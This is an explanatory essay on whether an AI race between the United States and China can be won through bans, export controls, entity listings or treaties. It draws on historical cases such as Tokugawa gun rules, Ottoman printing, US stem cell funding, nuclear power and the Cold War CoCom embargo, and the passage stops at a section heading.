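# Can an arms race over a transformative technology be won by law rather than by technical competition?

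## What would it mean to win a technology race by law?

An arms race is a rivalry in which each side builds up a capability mainly because it fears that the other will have more of it. Britain and Germany ran such a race in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran one in nuclear weapons. Politicians and company heads now often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as an arms race between the United States and China. A country in a race can try to build faster than its rival. It can also use law to forbid the technology, withhold what the rival needs, act against particular companies, or agree limits by treaty. Whether a race can be won by law depends heavily on what counts as winning, and people who disagree about these laws often have different results in mind.

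### Arms races and transformative technologies

Scholars of war use "arms race" more strictly. The political scientist Michael Wallace, whose definition *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies to AI, reserved the term for abnormal growth in military spending by two or more roughly matched nations, caused by the rivalry itself. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25 percent. AI did not meet this definition. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Far larger sums now go into AI, but mostly outside the military. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

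The looser sense, in which fear of the rival drives the effort, fits the present contest better, though some researchers doubt that both sides feel that fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China may still feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind.

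A transformative technology is one that could change the balance of economic or military power, as industrial machinery did. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than four fifths of the world's land. Nuclear weapons are the other usual comparison. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei expects AI to matter at least as much as nuclear weapons did, and likens a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI models in competition with Chinese developers and so stands to gain from laws that hold those developers back.

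A government can forbid warheads without disrupting anyone's business, because a warhead has only one purpose. AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, so *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* classes it with electricity and the combustion engine rather than with missiles. Any law that keeps AI from an army is likely to keep it from hospitals and banks as well.

### What AI is made from

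An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means processing huge quantities of text and other data on specialised chips. They need chips again to run the finished model for users. Compute is the computing capacity used for both. The American company Nvidia designs many of the most sought-after chips. Few factories can make them, using lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts these factories and machines among the physical limits on the race, along with electricity and elite engineers who number only in the hundreds. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control, and whoever closes it stops everyone downstream.

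Trained models and skilled people are inputs too, because each new model builds on what its makers learned from earlier ones. They are much harder to restrict than machinery. A model is a file, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Even when a company keeps the file secret, a competitor can ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers. This method, called distillation, cheaply passes on part of the original's ability. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) adds that AI knowledge also spreads through published papers and the hiring of competitors' researchers. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips but not what an engineer remembers, which is one reason so much of the legal effort against China has gone into hardware.

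### Four legal routes

**A ban on the technology.** A ban binds everyone within the jurisdiction of the state that passes it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced in September 2026, is the clearest current proposal. Congress has not passed it. The act would prohibit any "person or entity" from developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The ban would not bind a laboratory in Beijing or Paris. For developers abroad, the sponsors rely on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, so the ban needs the other routes to work beyond the border.

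**Denying inputs to a rival** means using law to keep it from getting the goods, knowledge or services it needs, while the technology stays lawful at home. The usual tool is an export control, a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad or requires a licence for it. From 1949 to 1994 the Western allies coordinated their technology embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Such rules act on sellers and intermediaries, so the rival can still make its own substitute, or buy from anyone willing to break the rules or able to get round them. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Sen. Tim Scott, lists the current ways round the controls as smuggling, middlemen in third countries, and remote access to chips that never enter China. The US government moved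 against remote access in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a new rule meant to stop Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres.

**Action against a named company.** A government can also single out one organisation. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. On November 23, 2026, it added seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the department had stalled on Megaspeed's listing for months. A listing restricts anyone who would supply the named company with controlled goods. It doesn't apply to unlisted companies in the same trade, and the listed company can still look for suppliers outside the reach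 of American law.

Only a treaty places the rival state itself under an obligation, and only if that state consents. Getting that consent is the main difficulty. Governments that sign must then impose the limits on their own companies. A treaty does not bind states that stay out, and a signatory can cheat in secret unless the others can check. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) considers a deal on pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development. Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that fixes it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wants an arms-control agreement modelled on Cold War détente, but saw little sign of one in June 2026.

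### Four meanings of success

A law might *stop* a technology, so that nobody ever has it, or *delay* its arrival. It might *keep a lead*, measured by lead time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Or it might make the race *less dangerous*, whoever is ahead.

Some invented dates show how much the middle two can differ. Suppose that, without any law, the leading country would reach some capability in 2030 and its follower in 2031. Suppose also, unrealistically, that neither country learns from the other or speeds up in response to it.

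| Measure | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Delay to the first arrival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 2030 | 2031 | none | 1 year |
| Export control that costs the follower two years | 2030 | 2033 | none | 3 years |
| Two-year pause by treaty, kept by both | 2032 | 2033 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Five-year ban in the leading country alone | 2035 | 2031 | 1 year | follower ahead by 4 years |

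The export control triples the lead without delaying the technology, while the treaty delays the technology worldwide and leaves the lead unchanged. None of the measures prevents the technology from being developed. The one-sided ban is the worst option in the table for a country that cares about its position, though someone who thinks the technology may be catastrophic might still value the one-year delay.

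Judging a race by dates also leaves out how dangerous it is. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the V-22, an American military aircraft developed under heavy schedule pressure. Its developers carried out 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The pressure came from a funding deadline, but a foreign rival can create the same pressure. A law that forced both sides to finish their tests would make a race safer even if it didn't change who was ahead. Denial could make a race more dangerous if the country being denied sees it as an attack and rushes.

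The American controls on advanced AI chips, which began in 2022, show how a policy can succeed by one standard and fail by another. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them "a failure" in May 2025. As Axios (2025) reported, he argued that they had fuelled a surging Chinese industry and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Amodei credits the same controls with a major part in America's overall lead in AI. The two judgments are compatible, because China's chip industry can grow while its AI developers stay behind, and a fall in Nvidia's sales is weak evidence of who has the better models. Huang also has a financial interest in the question. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites his complaint to investors that a $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry".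 His distinction between means and ends is still useful here: he told CNN, in remarks that Notebookcheck reported, that "depriving someone of technology is not a goal, it's a tactic".

People who agree that winning means having a lead may still disagree about what the lead should be in. Scott told the Senate hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", while Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts at least five contests with China, including those to invent AI technology, use it in the economy and shape what the rest of the world uses. It gives the United States at best a narrow lead in invention and a more precarious position in the others. Brookings finds Chinese policymakers more interested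 in efficient models and wide adoption than in reaching human-level AI first. If so, a law could preserve America's lead in the most capable models without affecting much of what China is trying to do.

How much a short lead is worth depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group sees the fundamental question as whether this process, once it runs without human help, will give the frontrunner a decisive advantage or unfold gradually. A lead of a few months could settle the race in the first case, but in the second it is an ordinary commercial advantage that the next good product may wipe out.

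### The main positions

Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and withhold both from adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also asks developers to slow down so that safety work can keep up, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Huang would sell chips to China, within some limits for national security, and build faster. He expects Chinese customers to stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it, and Chinese chipmakers to improve sooner if they cannot. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) describes a choice between dominating world markets and building a wall around chip design and manufacture. Mueller, the project's director, sides with Huang, though he does not sell chips himself. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's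 big chip blunder*, he argues that export controls must keep spreading through the digital economy to work, and that they push Chinese firms towards local suppliers.

Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence for everyone and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. They argue more from the need to control the machines than from rivalry with China. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

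Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, thinks it is futile to ban technologies. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his website The Technium, he looked for large-scale bans over the past thousand years and found about 40, which he judged to be "in effect postponements". He allows that a postponement can be useful to those who want one.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson deny that there is an AI race to win. They argue that AI has no finish line, and that knowledge about it spreads so easily that rapid progress by the leader tends to help the follower advance too. They still think an American lead is worth having, but they would weigh its benefits against the harms of unregulated development, as governments do with drugs or cars.

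## Have legal bans stopped technologies that people wanted?

People who have searched history for bans on technology disagree about what they found. Kevin Kelly's survey on The Technium covers about 40 large bans, which he thinks only delayed the technologies. A 2006 chart in the survey plots each ban's length against the year it began. A few early bans lasted centuries. By Kelly's count, Ming China forbade exploration ships for three centuries and Italy forbade silk reeling for two. Later bans were shorter, and Kelly thinks this is because technologies now replace one another so quickly that bans soon become obsolete.

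Part of the decline comes from how Kelly built the chart, which includes only bans that had ended by 2006. A ban that began in 1500 could have lasted up to 506 years and still appear, but one that began in 1980 could appear only if it ended within 26 years. The chart would therefore show shorter bans in recent times even if bans had not become less durable. Kelly also measured how long bans stayed in force, not how well they worked, which he concedes is a much harder question.

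Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, thinks restraint is more common than people suppose. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that states and companies delayed or abandoned. Many are weapons, including dozens of nuclear weapons programmes, but the list also has French hovertrains, nuclear-powered aircraft and OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet. Law played no obvious part in many of these decisions, as governments dropped projects because of cost, risk or quarrels between departments. English investors, however, ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

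Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made a similar list of technologies that she guessed were valuable and that concerns about safety or ethics had drastically slowed. One entry is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes some 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. AI Impacts, Grace's research group on the future of AI, went on to collect such examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which it defines as cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to others.

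### Why the lists mislead

Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the dangerous weapons that states built and rarely hear about the ones that nobody built. Some decisions to hold back left no public record. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume that it would never have worked, even if its sponsors gave it up for political or moral reasons.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A ban is easiest to keep when few people want what it forbids, so a list of successful bans will include many technologies that were not worth much to anyone. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls a version of this problem the biggest reason to doubt the project's own cases. AI Impacts had studied three: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) and human challenge trials,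 in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars were at stake, but it was unclear who could have collected the money. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, a benefit that would tempt a health ministry more than a company. Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly.

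People sometimes held back for reasons other than law. Korzekwa reports that opposition from climate scientists and activists, rather than a general prohibition, had prevented geoengineering experiments. That sort of taboo can weaken quickly. After the influential atmospheric scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

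Valuable technologies also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If a government had banned penicillin research from 1928 to 1939, the ban would now look like the cause of the eleven-year delay.

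None of these surveys can give a success rate for bans, because there is no list of every ban governments have tried, with a measure of how much people wanted each technology beforehand. Individual cases are more informative, especially where researchers can compare what happened under the law with what would probably have happened without it.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Kelly and Maas both cite Japan's ban on firearms, though Kelly says it lasted a century and Maas says 250 years. The case became famous through *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Japanese armies had used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth century. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using them after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than 200 years, which he took as proof that people can control technology. In *a giant step back* (1979), Dartmouth Alumni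 Magazine's reviewer doubted that the example of a feudal country, closed to outsiders and enjoying a long peace, could prove such a general claim.

Historians of Japan make the more basic objection that the Japanese kept their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their evidence. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender swords, bows, spears and firearms, but mainly to stop them carrying swords, so that people could tell warriors from everyone else. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, villagers owned guns and used them to hunt boar, deer and other animals that damaged crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 and the warriors only 200.

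The shoguns' gun regulations had some effect. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how they restricted gunmaking from 1607 and later required villagers to hold licences. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by the end of the century. With so little business, they had little reason to improve their designs. Even so, perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation, most of them old. The shoguns depended on local lords to apply the rules, and the lords often did so only for show.

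Shooting at people became rare in Japan. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village whose people took bows, spears or guns to a dispute over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding that lords and protesting villagers would not fire on each other. The threats and the understanding restrained this use of guns, but half the farmhouses in some districts still had them. No foreign enemy tested this arrangement, because Japan had no serious foreign conflict between its failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s and the nineteenth century.

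### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The historian Kathryn Schwartz looked for the decrees behind the supposed Ottoman ban on printed books and could not find them. By the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II imposed the ban in the 1480s on pain of death, Selim I confirmed it in 1515, and it lasted until 1727. Schwartz traced this claim to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence for it, as her former teacher Blair (2023) recounts. She did find decrees on printing from two later sultans. In 1588 Murad III told officials to protect two European merchants who were importing books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and in 1727 Ahmed III gave Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, permission to print.

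Schwartz argues that historians asked the wrong question. In her summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she says they took Europe's experience as normal, expected print to revolutionise any society, and so looked for whatever had stopped the Ottomans.

Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, accepts that the early decrees are missing but still thinks there was a ban in practice. We don't know how many decrees from that period have survived, so their absence may mean little. The permit of 1727 presents printing as a Western technique new to Muslims, and it does not cover books of religious law, theology or commentary on the Koran. Nicolas de Nicolay, a French traveller whose book appeared in English in 1585, wrote that refugees from Spain and Portugal had set up presses in the empire for several languages but "are not permitted to print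 the Turkie or Arabian tongue". That rule may have applied only to non-Muslims.

The Ottoman Empire may have been slow to adopt printing for economic reasons rather than because of a ban. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had been a prisoner of the Ottomans, denied that printing was illegal. He wrote that the Turks wanted to protect the livelihoods of the tens of thousands of people in Constantinople who copied books by hand. If law had been the only obstacle, printing should have spread quickly once it was permitted in 1727, but Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century. The delay isn't conclusive evidence, because the permit went to a single press and excluded the religious books that many readers wanted.

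The Ottomans undoubtedly took a long time to sanction printing in their own language, almost three centuries according to *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010). It is unclear how much of that delay was due to law, so the case is poor evidence either that bans work or that they are ruinous.

### Embryonic stem cells in the United States

Much better measurements exist for stem cell research. Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's cell types, and scientists first isolated them in 1998. Extracting them destroyed embryos, which many Americans opposed on moral grounds. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory.

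This policy limited funding but did not ban the research. Scientists could still create new lines with private, state or local funds, though anyone who also held a federal grant had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, enforced the policy by choosing what to fund. It had no authority over scientists in other countries. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

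Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what the policy did to American research. They identified the field's founding papers from 1998 to 2000 and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited them each year. They then did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and that the policy left alone. Their technique, called difference-in-differences, works by subtraction:

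*effect of the policy = change in American stem cell research − change in American RNA interference research*

The subtraction removes anything that affected both fields alike, such as the spread of science to new countries or the disruption after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The remaining difference is the policy's effect, provided that the two fields would otherwise have developed in the same way. The method misses research that took entirely new directions and did not cite the founding papers.

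American stem cell research ran 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the field recovered from 2004 to 2007. Research at elite universities recovered almost completely. Furman and colleagues think scientists there found other money. Harvard, for example, began a large fundraising campaign soon after Bush's announcement, and private money for the field seems to have roughly matched public money in the following years. Furman and colleagues also think other scientists carried on by working with partners in countries with looser rules.

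Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, followed the field to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. Scientists based in America contributed to 34 percent of the world's 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 29 percent of papers on other stem cells and 34 percent of papers on RNA interference over the same period. This result is compatible with an early shortfall, which barely shows in a total for the decade because few scientists anywhere published on human embryonic stem cells before 2004. By 2007 American states were providing $250 million a year for the research, and nearly 30 percent of American papers had a foreign co-author.

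The policy did more damage to the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite research by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists' record in deriving new cell lines fell about 6 percent behind their record in the field overall. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them a real chance to make a difference.

Countries with stricter rules lagged further in human embryonic stem cell research. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as constrained, and most countries in this category made the research illegal while allowing work on other stem cells. The ten produced 28 percent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic ones. Some of that gap may exist because countries that disapprove of the research probably also have fewer scientists who want to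 do it. Still, criminal laws seem to have suppressed research at home far more effectively than funding rules did. Neither kind of law stopped the field, and countries with flexible rules produced over half of its papers worldwide.

### Nuclear power

Italy banned nuclear power after a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to shut down its plants. The United States never banned reactors, but its safety rules made them very expensive. Korzekwa estimates that American construction costs rose tenfold.

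He also explains how rules on building plants can hold back the technology. Manufacturers usually learn by doing, so each doubling of the total they have built cuts the cost of the next unit by a constant fraction. If that fraction is 20 percent, then after 16 plants, or four doublings, the next plant costs about 41 percent as much as the first (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An industry that stops at two plants only gets the cost down to 80 percent. Nuclear power in America and France seems to have followed this pattern until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs began to rise, which reduced the number of plants further.

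Costs rose in France as well, though much more slowly, so American regulation can't be the only cause. Even so, nuclear power is the clearest case of law helping to hold back a useful technology for half a century. Korzekwa estimates that some countries have lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by limiting nuclear power, partly because of pollution from the fuels they burned instead.

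Several things made the rules easy to keep. A reactor takes years to build and nobody can hide one. Much of its benefit is cleaner air, which an electricity company can't charge for. Regulators had little reason to relent, since the public blames them for approving a plant that fails and gives them no credit for one that works. A country that gave up reactors also had little to fear from a neighbour that kept them, since it could buy the neighbour's electricity, as Italy could from France.

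### Modified crops and edited babies

Europe has resisted genetically modified crops since the late 1990s. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. The ruling had little effect on what European farmers planted. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation of a modified crop on their own territory even if the EU has approved it, and more than half have done so. In 2019 farmers worldwide planted about 190 million hectares of modified crops, but just over 100,000 of those hectares were in the EU, nearly all of them in Spain.

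Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops are not hard to enforce, because inspectors can test a field of maize. Europe also gives up less than it seems to, because its livestock farmers get much of the benefit by feeding their animals imported modified soya. The rules may now be loosening. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament reached a provisional deal to exempt many gene-edited crops, the next generation of the technology, from the strict regime. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists modified crops only as a plausible case of resisted temptation, one that the group has not investigated.

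Almost everyone has refrained from heritable gene editing, which alters an embryo in a way that the resulting child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the FDA's budget to stop the agency from considering applications for clinical trials. Dozens of other countries prohibit the practice.

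Grace finds embryo editing a striking case because countries have held back without any explicit agreement, although she thinks the technology would make them more competitive. An ambitious government might agree, but most parents have little use for embryo editing so far. Couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease can usually have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. The equipment for editing is common in biology laboratories, and the world learned of He Jiankui's experiment only after the twins had been conceived, so a determined clinic could probably break the law in secret. Few doctors have wanted to, given the risk to the child and the certainty of disgrace. That could change as the method becomes safer. He Jiankui announced his experiment only eight years ago, and in 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos.

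### Which delays lasted

The table compares the six cases. "Value" here means how much more a technology was worth to the people the law restrained than the best alternative they could use.

| Case | Value | Rare equipment | Easy to see | Rival outside the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | High against crop pests, low for war in peacetime | No | Partly | No active enemy | Guns stayed; shooting at people became rare for two centuries |
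| Ottoman printing | Disputed, with many copyists at work | Presses and type | Yes | European printers, but no threat | Almost three centuries' delay, cause uncertain |
| US stem cell funding | High | Cell lines, which other countries could supply | Yes | Yes, in several countries | Shortfall of about three years |
| Nuclear power | High for society, lower for owners | Yes | Yes | Other countries built reactors, but posed no threat by it | Decades of delay in some countries |
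| Modified crops in Europe | Modest, with imports allowed | No | Yes | Foreign farmers, who sell to Europe | Over 25 years of very little planting |
| Embryo editing | Low while screening works | No | No | Hardly any | Eight years since the first births |

In the table, long delays are more consistently associated with low value to the user than with any other factor. Where people badly wanted the technology, they found a way to keep it. Japanese villagers needed guns to protect their crops, and the authorities eventually licensed the guns. American biologists wanted to work with stem cells and found other funders. Nuclear power is a partial exception, because it was worth a great deal to society, but the companies that would have had to fight for it stood to gain only part of that value.

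A ban is easier to enforce when a technology needs rare equipment and is hard to hide, as with reactors. A ban doesn't seem to need these conditions to work, since embryo editing meets neither and has hardly spread. They don't guarantee success either. Stem cell scientists publish their work under their own names, yet the American restriction had only a brief effect. The restriction's narrowness may explain this better than the technology does, because Bush's policy blocked only one source of money.

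A ban can survive even when rivals ignore it. Germany kept its stem cell laws while Britain and Israel moved ahead, and most European countries have kept genetically modified crops out of their fields while American farmers planted them. Those governments could tolerate falling behind. These patterns are suggestive at best, because they come from only six well-known cases that were not chosen at random.

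AI has some of the features that helped past bans and lacks others. It depends on scarce chips and large data centres, which would make a law easier to enforce. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine, and he expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power. Maas adds that restraint came more easily where a technology had no profitable uses before it was finished, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it, and he thinks these conditions are weaker or missing in AI. A law that prevents most nuclear plants prevents most of the harm, because two plants are roughly twice as risky as one. But Korzekwa warns that if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, a law as successful as nuclear regulation would not be enough.

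None of the six was an arms race. Stem cell research came closest, because Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for it hoping to gain an advantage, but they were competing for scientific standing and future medicines. The Ottomans, who were slow to adopt printing, readily adopted foreign weapons. In a 1560 letter that Pearse quotes, Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq wrote that no nation had been readier to take up useful foreign inventions, and gave as examples the cannon and mortars that the Turks had copied from the Christians they were fighting.

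## What did export controls achieve before AI?

Governments that restricted stem cell research or genetically modified crops could tolerate other countries going ahead with them. The United States and its allies felt differently about the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. For the next 45 years they tried to keep advanced technology away from it during an arms race, and American officials tried to estimate how many years ahead they were.

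### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on January 1, 1950. Its seven original members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including Canada, West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the restricted goods, did not join and cooperated only informally.

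CoCom was not based on a treaty. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing. Members promised one another to follow rules they had adopted unanimously, and kept the proceedings secret. West German officials thought that CoCom would collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because France and others would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

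At first the United States could insist that Western Europe follow its embargo. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. A 1951 law provided for ending aid to any country that sold embargoed goods, though Washington never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

The members kept three lists. The lists for weapons and atomic energy caused little argument. The third covered dual-use industrial goods, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive of these, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to keep track of how buyers used the rest.

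A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception. Delegates considered these requests weekly, and any member could block one, but members seldom did. In 1974 they refused 12 of 1,380 requests. In 1977 they refused 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of the 31. The United States was also the biggest applicant and received about half of the approved exceptions, largely because its companies led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

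CoCom had no power to punish anyone. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes an office with about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Each government decided which sales to bring before the committee, so a country could avoid a refusal by not submitting a sale. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government approved the sale because French companies already sold similar presses there. CoCom then refused it because France had never admitted to the French sales.

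### How many years did the embargo gain?

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) collects the main estimates of the controls' effect. The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard work on Soviet imports of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped delay progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Mountain did not separate the effect of the controls from the other causes of that lead, and he was judging a policy he had run.

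The Defense Department later made a gloomier estimate from documents that a KGB officer had leaked to the West. It calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The midpoints of those ranges are 11 and 5 years. If an 11-year lead means that Soviet engineers were making what Americans had made 11 years earlier, they covered about 16 years of American progress in ten.

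These official figures are hard to reconcile. If the lead in microelectronics was still 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, it should have been well above Mountain's estimate of two to five years in 1978. Mountain was writing about electronics more broadly, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The Defense Department also wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to blame smuggling for all Soviet gains and give Soviet engineers little credit.

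Soviet missiles give further reason to doubt such estimates. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Donald MacKenzie on how these missiles were guided. He found that Western analysts had underestimated what Soviet engineers learned from German experts after the Second World War, and overestimated the importance of imported parts. Soviet designers also worked around their weakness in computing by giving submarine-launched missiles guidance systems that took sightings of stars and needed less computing power than the American designs.

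The effects of smaller embargoes are easier to measure. In 1962 the United States tried to stop the Soviet Union from completing an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe by cutting off its supply of wide steel pipe. West German companies cancelled their contracts under pressure, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviets to expand their own pipe industry. A later agreement among Western suppliers to withhold missile technology seems to have delayed India longer. Dinshaw Mistry, cited by Gallagher and colleagues, estimates that making key missile components at home took India five years longer than buying them abroad would have, and cost 10 percent more. Even so, in 1999 India tested a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead 2,000 kilometres.

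Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than the embargo did. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new equipment risked missing them. Factories also had few links with suppliers in other industries, so a technique that worked in one plant did not spread. By the time engineers had copied a Western production line, Western companies had moved on to a better one.

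The chemical industry is good evidence for this view, because the Soviets could buy much of what they wanted for it legally. They imported many Western plants but did not learn to build their own. Managers at one plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the valve should be turned three times counterclockwise with both hands.

A country that can't reproduce the equipment it imports must buy or steal each new generation, and an embargo makes that harder every time. Soviet industry's weakness may therefore have made CoCom more effective than it would have been against a more capable rival. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to be less effective against China, whose companies are much better than Soviet industry was at learning from foreign technology.

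### Toshiba and Kongsberg

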